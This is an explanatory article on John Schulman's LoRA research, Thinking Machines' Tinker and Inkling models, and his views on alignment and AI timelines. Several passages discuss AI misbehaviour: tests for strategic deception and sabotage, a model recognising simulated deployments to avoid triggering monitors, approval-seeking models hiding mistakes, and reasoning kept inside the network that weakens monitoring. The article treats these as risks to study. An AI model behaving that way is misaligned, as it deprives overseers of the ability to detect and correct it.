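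With LoRA, one server can hold a single copy of the base model along with many customers' adapters. Training also takes less arithmetic. For each matrix, full fine-tuning does three large multiplications: to produce the output, pass the error signal back, and work out how to change W. LoRA skips the third and adds some small ones. An N × N matrix then takes 2N² + 6Nr operations instead of 3N², or about 67% as many in the example above.

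To find out whether LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning, Schulman's team tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, using an instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset. They searched for the best learning rate in every case, because a rate that suits full fine-tuning is far too low for LoRA and would have made it look worse than it is. The best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times higher, and the team had no adequate theory for why.

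LoRA matched full fine-tuning under two main conditions:

- The adapter has to cover all the layers, above all the MLP layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Many earlier users had followed the original advice to adapt only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only one with 240 million.
- The adapter has to be large enough for the data. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

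Very large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some tests, and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

The most striking result was in reinforcement learning. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school and competition mathematics, rewarding correct answers. They used PPO's objective without the clip, with advantages much like GRPO's. Even rank-1 LoRA matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiment. With a Qwen model on a larger and harder set of problems, adapters of different sizes again learned almost identically to the full model, and both kinds of training led the model to backtrack and check its own work.

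RL may need so little room because each answer provides little information about what is being rewarded. The policy gradient from one answer is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends on the policy and the answer sampled from it, so the reward enters only through the advantage, which is a single number. If that number can take B distinguishable values, the update can carry at most log₂ B bits about what is being rewarded, or one bit if answers are marked right or wrong. A written solution used for imitation carries roughly one bit per token, so a thousand-token solution can carry around a thousand bits.

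In the competition-mathematics experiment, the model generated 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. Each answer provided at most one bit of information, so the total was at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters, and earlier work suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million answers, so by this reasoning an adapter of modest rank could have stored everything the model learned in training. Schulman's team predicted that LoRA could replicate that result.

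The argument has limits, most of which are stated in the study. It applies to policy gradient methods with a single reward at the end. An algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings could absorb far more information from each attempt. Counting bits also can't show that a low-rank matrix is a suitable form for storing what was learned, so the case depends on the experiments. The RL experiments were all in mathematics, with models of about 8 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training library, gives instructions for reproducing the results, which is useful because Thinking Machines was about to start selling LoRA training.

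### Tinker

Two days after the study came out, Thinking Machines announced Tinker, its first product. Kellogg (2025), in *ThinkyMachines*, described it as an interface for LoRA training and thought the study had given the method legitimacy before the launch. Users supply the data, the loss function and the training loop, while the company hosts the model and runs the computation. Because customers train separate adapters, they can share a base model. Tinker also lets outsiders train models with RL, which the OpenAI fine-tuning service that Schulman had discussed with Patel did not offer.

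### The departures of January 2026

Three months later, on 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rehiring two Thinking Machines co-founders, Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, set out conflicting reports about Zoph. Murati reportedly told staff that Thinking Machines had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, reportedly told her own staff that two days before he was fired, Zoph had said he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. Neither company would discuss the matter on the record with Fortune. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta late in 2025.

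Kahn and Goldman suggest several causes: richer offers from bigger companies, a shortage of computing power and uncertainty about what Thinking Machines would sell. The direct testimony comes mostly from one unnamed former OpenAI researcher, who thought money mattered more. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion the previous July but had released only Tinker.

Schulman stayed at Thinking Machines. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (September 2026) introduced him and two other guests as researchers at "openish companies", a description Thinking Machines had earned by then.

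### Inkling

On 15 July 2026 the company released Inkling, a model it had trained from scratch. Anyone can download the weights, change them and use them commercially. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the network is divided into 256 "experts" and each token passes through six of them, plus two that every token uses. The company pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. In the last phase of training, it also used data generated by other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

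Thinking Machines said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 77.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best open model in the company's comparison and 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The company offered Inkling as a good base for customization through Tinker. Few people could run it themselves, since even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory.

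Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, and users can train away its refusals, so testing before release matters more than it does for a closed model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes tests of whether Inkling flatters or manipulates users, encourages delusions, or helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some tests used versions of the model with refusals suppressed. The company also tested for loss of control, meaning strategic deception and sabotage by the model, and found Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities". It acknowledged that the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that were indirect or framed as role-play, and advised developers to add their own filters.

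The day after the release, the programmer Simon Willison complained in *Inkling* (2026) that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. Thinking Machines Lab's later post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, gave some of the missing details. Four outside organizations had tested the model: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company had also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models could.

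Neither document gives scores for the tests of weapons, hacking or sabotage, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. Thinking Machines also used a relative standard, asking whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that from models people could already download. This is sensible for one release, but if every developer does it, each new model raises the baseline for the next, and nobody has to decide whether the baseline is acceptable. The company did say its approach would have to change as its models neared the frontier.

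Thinking Machines Lab was more cautious with the next generation. Inkling 2 Small, announced on 5 November 2026, has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. At first the company offered it only through Tinker, where it can monitor use and withdraw access. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company said it planned to release the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave the model 31 on its general index, 18 points more than the first Inkling-Small. That would make it the highest-scoring open model from outside China once its weights were released, though it used about four times as many tokens per task as its predecessor.

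Inkling 2 Mini, released with open weights on 20 November, is small enough for a laptop. It runs its middle layers three times for every token, so it does more of its reasoning inside the network and writes less of it down. That could make it harder to supervise by reading its written reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) includes a study of how well people can still monitor such a model.

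## What does he think about alignment and the pace of AI?

Schulman recorded his May 2024 interview with Patel while he was running post-training at OpenAI, shortly before he took over alignment research there. For much of it, Patel pressed him on what OpenAI would do if AGI arrived the following year.

### If AGI came early

Schulman said OpenAI might want to slow training and deployment until it understood well what the system could and would do. That could mean not training a smarter version, keeping the system in a sealed-off environment, or limiting how widely people could use it. Patel pointed out that other companies would probably have reached about the same level. Schulman agreed this was a problem because companies racing to stay ahead may compromise on safety. The large developers would need to agree on limits to deployment, to further training, or to the riskier kinds of training.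 He thought they could, because training the largest models costs so much that only a few organizations can do it.

Asked what the developers would be waiting for, Schulman said, "I don't have a good answer to that." He also wasn't sure how long an agreement to wait could last. He thought that if the developers solved the technical problems of alignment well enough in the meantime, they could deploy very capable systems that did what people wanted while preventing catastrophic misuse.

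He hoped to avoid a lockdown, because capability would build up out of public view and then be released all at once. He preferred developers to keep releasing systems slightly better than the last, with safety improving at the same pace, and to slow down if things began to look scary. Each new system would then be close to what people already knew. After a sudden jump, that experience would be less useful, and he wanted several safeguards at once: simulated deployments harsher than real use, a model that behaves well on its own and resists misuse, and a monitoring system to catch whatever still went wrong.

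Six days after the interview came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reviewed it in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman*, with Schulman's new job in mind. He was pleasantly surprised. He thought Schulman had no good plan for alignment but knew it, and he had never heard a good plan for AGI arriving early in several places either. His main complaint was that Schulman relied on gradual change and on scaling up a collection of messy safeguards, which could all fail at around the same time once a system could outsmart the people using them.

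Schulman had discussed sudden jumps, and his answer was to add more layers of safeguards. But layers help only if they fail for different reasons, and a model that can recognize a simulated deployment might also be able to avoid triggering a monitor.

### Why RLHF felt safe

In 2024, Schulman told Patel that RLHF felt very safe because the model is only trying to write a message that a person will like, and has "no concern about anything else in the world". He was less sure about a model that uses tools over a long sequence of actions, because it might do all sorts of strange things to get its result.

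Even then, he doubted instrumental convergence, the classic worry that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources because these are useful for almost anything. Schulman found it hard to imagine why a system asked to code a small web app would first try to take over the world, but he accepted that an instruction such as "make money" might lead to nefarious behaviour.

Mowshowitz called this answer worrisome, since a narrow task doesn't guarantee narrow methods. Schulman had already conceded part of the point with his remark about tools. But he also expected models to carry out whole coding projects within a year or two, so his reassurance applied best to a kind of system that he thought would soon be out of date.

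It is incomplete even for a chatbot. Schulman's own work on reward model overoptimization had shown that an answer can please people without being good. Although a model that optimizes only for approval has no reason to seize power, it has a reason to hide its mistakes.

### The Model Spec

Seeking approval also raises the question of whose approval counts. Patel asked whether an aligned system would do what its user wanted or bring about an outcome everyone was happy with. Schulman said that RLHF would need to change a lot for high-stakes uses, and that developers would have to make compromises between people with different interests. He pointed to the Model Spec, a document OpenAI was releasing about how its models should behave.

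He explained that it deals with four groups: the end user, the developer whose app the user may be using, OpenAI, which doesn't want its models to expose it to legal risk, and the rest of humanity. He stressed that this wasn't necessarily the order of priority, and added that the model itself might one day be a fifth. As a rough rule, the model should follow the instructions of users and developers, and OpenAI should step in when this would harm other people's happiness or way of life. Otherwise he wanted to avoid paternalism and for the models to mostly be "an extension of people's will".

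A general rule doesn't settle the hard cases, so the Model Spec works through examples of them. Schulman wanted it to be something people could act on rather than a list of nice-sounding principles.

Patel wondered whether written instructions could ever replace the thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model, which capture preferences that people struggle to put into words. Schulman guessed that a shorter document could capture most of those preferences, because large models have already learned a lot about moral theories and what people find helpful. The document would only have to specify one style and morality, though it would still have to be fairly long. In the study of model specifications that he later wrote with Anthropic researchers, AI judges sometimes interpreted the same principle differently, which is a reason for caution about relying on written instructions.

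### Keeping people in charge of companies

Schulman hoped that people would keep directing AI systems even after those systems could run a successful business by themselves. He said people could remain the source of AI's aims because it has no desires of its own unless developers put them there.

Patel replied that if AI speeds up every part of a company except the decisions reserved for people, those decisions become the bottleneck. He argued that a rival that removes the people will move faster and win, and that the same is true of countries. Schulman accepted the logic and said that if companies without people did outcompete the rest, governments would have to forbid running a whole company that way.

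It is unclear who would check every company, or what would happen if China refused. Schulman said that either every country would have to agree or all the companies providing the models would have to impose the requirement, and he admitted that this would be difficult. Mowshowitz thought Schulman was confused about which regulations would be workable, but added that regulation hadn't been Schulman's job.

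Schulman's better argument was that the problem might be less severe at first, because AI-run companies could do better than those run by people most of the time and still fail badly in unusual situations. Making people liable for the damage would give companies a reason to keep a person in charge. This argument holds only while the systems remain less reliable than people. Schulman thought letting AI run companies might be all right if it became fully benevolent, more accountable than people and better at running everything.

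### What he predicted in 2024

At the end of the episode, Patel asked Schulman for his median estimate of when AI would replace him in his job. "Maybe five years," he said, which points to about 2029. The "plan for 2027 AGI" in the episode's title was not his forecast. When Patel asked earlier about AGI arriving within a year, Schulman said he didn't think it would, then added, "It could be two or three years instead." He was allowing for a possibility so that the discussion could continue.

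He also told Patel that in one or two years, models might carry out a whole coding project from high-level instructions, writing the files, testing the program and fixing what went wrong, instead of suggesting how to write a single function. He expected this to come mainly from training on longer tasks, including with RL, and from models getting better at recovering from their mistakes.

He was right, as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both launched in 2025, work in this way. In October 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that coding agents had made AI research much easier and that good ideas were gaining value relative to good execution. Schulman was also right about the limits when he said that longer tasks alone wouldn't be enough for AGI, and that models might still lack an expert's taste and ability to deal with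 ambiguity.

Mowshowitz had found it odd that Schulman didn't seem to appreciate what the five-year forecast would mean. Schulman's job was AI research, and a system that could do it could help build its successor, which could then do the same, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.

### The forecasts of September 2026

Recursive self-improvement was the main subject when Schulman returned to Patel's podcast. The other guests were Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the conversation, gives their forecasts:

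| Time from September 2026 | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote office worker that can handle complex month-long projects | About 1 year, but uneven | 3 years | About 1 year with good software interfaces, 2 if it must use a browser |
| AI researchers ten times as productive | 2 years | 2 years | 5–10 years |
| Superintelligence: AI better than top experts at all intellectual work done on a computer | 3–4 years | About 5 years | 5–10 years |

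Schulman now seems to expect faster AI progress than he did in 2024. His forecast for superintelligence points to late 2029 or 2030, close to the date he gave in 2024 for losing his job to AI, but superintelligence is much harder to achieve than an AI that can replace one researcher. He also told Patel that AI research is relatively easy for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics, which suggests that AI should replace him before people in many other jobs.

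Others in the field disagree by much more than a year or two. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Daniel Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Patel himself expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

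Lambert thinks so many leading researchers expect AI to overtake them soon because they see how quickly it is improving at engineering and take this as a sign that it will improve at everything. He agrees that models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years, but doubts that this will make them "dramatically different in nature". The same objection could be made to Schulman's point about code and mathematics, since research requires knowing which experiment to run as well as writing the code for it.

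### His case for slower progress

Schulman made much the same point when Patel opened by asking him for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. He described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, who say it must be AGI, and then "it starts to feel dumb after a month or so". Each model catches up with people in some areas, but its remaining weaknesses, especially poor judgement and an inability to check its own work well enough, hold everything else back. He said it was hard to predict how many more times the cycle would repeat.

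This is Patel's argument about companies applied to research. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI lets her do it a hundred times faster. The other half of her work takes as long as before, so she gets only about twice as much done. To make her ten times as productive without speeding up the rest, AI would have to take over at least 90% of her work. O'Neill gave a longer forecast because he saw his own ability to absorb results and choose the next experiment as the bottleneck.

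The calculation leaves out the additional experiments AI could run that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Two months after the interview, Patel (2026) argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI was already greatly speeding up progress at the leading companies, citing METR, an independent evaluator that had spent three months inside Anthropic. But evidence of faster progress doesn't show how much more each researcher gets done. Progress also depends on computing power, so a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity need not make models improve ten times as fast.

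Schulman had another reason to be careful about forecasts. 张 reports him as saying that in OpenAI's early days, people suspected that predicting the next word would never produce intelligence, because the important parts of a text contribute so little to the total error that noise would obscure them. They thought they needed a better objective, but it turned out they didn't. He said many of the most important advances have come from models generalizing in ways nobody had good reason to expect, as when training on tasks with checkable answers also improves performance on tasks without them.

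### The last human task

If AI takes over the technical work, Schulman thinks the last thing left for people to do will be to specify what they want. He treats this as the first part of alignment, because somebody has to work out the right goal before a developer can make a system pursue it. He said post-training teams are large because people have to judge how a model should behave in so many different situations.

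He also worries that too few people are making these judgements. RL already narrows a model's range, so its stories repeat the same themes and character names. Many developers of open models also train them on the output of Anthropic's Claude, and he complained that the resulting models all share Claude's verbal habits.

He anticipated this in 2024, when he told Patel that hired labellers might be pasting their tasks into a chatbot and handing in its answers, and that smaller companies were probably copying larger companies' models to get started. His own company also trained Inkling partly on other models' output.

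### "The Future Worth Building Is Human"

Thinking Machines had given this worry as one of its reasons for existing. In July 2026, days before releasing Inkling, the company published a statement of its mission, "to build AI that extends human will and judgment". The wording is very close to what Schulman had said about the Model Spec two years earlier.

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* borrows its central argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek held that central planning fails because no planner, however intelligent, can gather all the knowledge scattered among people. A shopkeeper, for example, knows things about her customers and her street that she couldn't fully write down, and that may be out of date next month. The company thinks a single, centrally trained AI would have the same problem. It therefore argues that organizations should train their own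 models and keep adapting them, and that AI should work with people through live conversation instead of "a small text box and a long wait".

The company makes exceptions for chess and much of mathematics, where AI needs no human participation because the goal is fixed, people can state it exactly, and all the relevant information is visible. It says most work doesn't meet these conditions.

It makes a similar argument about values. If a few companies decide what every model values, whoever takes control of those companies gains enormous power, and even a well-meaning company will build in its own preferences. Each company also uses its current model to generate training data for the next and to judge the results, so the current model's character carries over to the next. Thinking Machines wants many models, trained by different people, that disagree and compete. It says users' values should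 be in the weights, because prompts change a model only superficially, and a central model that prompts could change deeply would be easy to attack.

This differs substantially from the Model Spec, despite the similar wording. In 2024 Schulman wanted AI to extend people's will within limits that OpenAI set, partly on behalf of the rest of humanity. The statement says a single specification for alignment suppresses creativity and diversity. But if every owner decides a model's values, it isn't clear who will represent the people the owner might harm. The company concedes that people who can shape a model can also shape it for harmful ends. It promises research into making models safer without taking them away from their owners, but doesn't yet have a solution.

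In 2024 Patel raised the strongest objection to keeping people involved, which is that companies that do so may lose to those that don't. Thinking Machines answers that people's local knowledge makes AI more useful, so companies that draw on it should win. If so, the regulation Schulman had suggested to Patel would be unnecessary.

But Hayek's argument shows only that knowledge has to be used where it arises, not that a person has to use it. An AI that ran the shop's till, watched the shelves and talked to the customers could learn much of what the shopkeeper knows.

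For now there is a technical obstacle. According to 张, O'Neill told Patel that models trained by imitation begin to lose their general abilities after hundreds of small updates from one company's data. RL causes less of this damage but also teaches the model less that is new. The three guests still expected the time between updates to shrink from months to weeks, days and eventually hours. If Schulman is right about superintelligence, AI will surpass top experts at all computer-based work by about 2030, and the shopkeeper's advantage will lie mainly in what she can see and touch.

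She would still have the right to decide what the shop is for, and Schulman expects people to keep that task longest. Competition alone won't protect that right if a shop without her makes more money. In 2024 his answer was a rule that all countries would adopt or all model providers would enforce. The statement contains no such proposal, and a provider that lets customers download the weights can no longer enforce such a rule.
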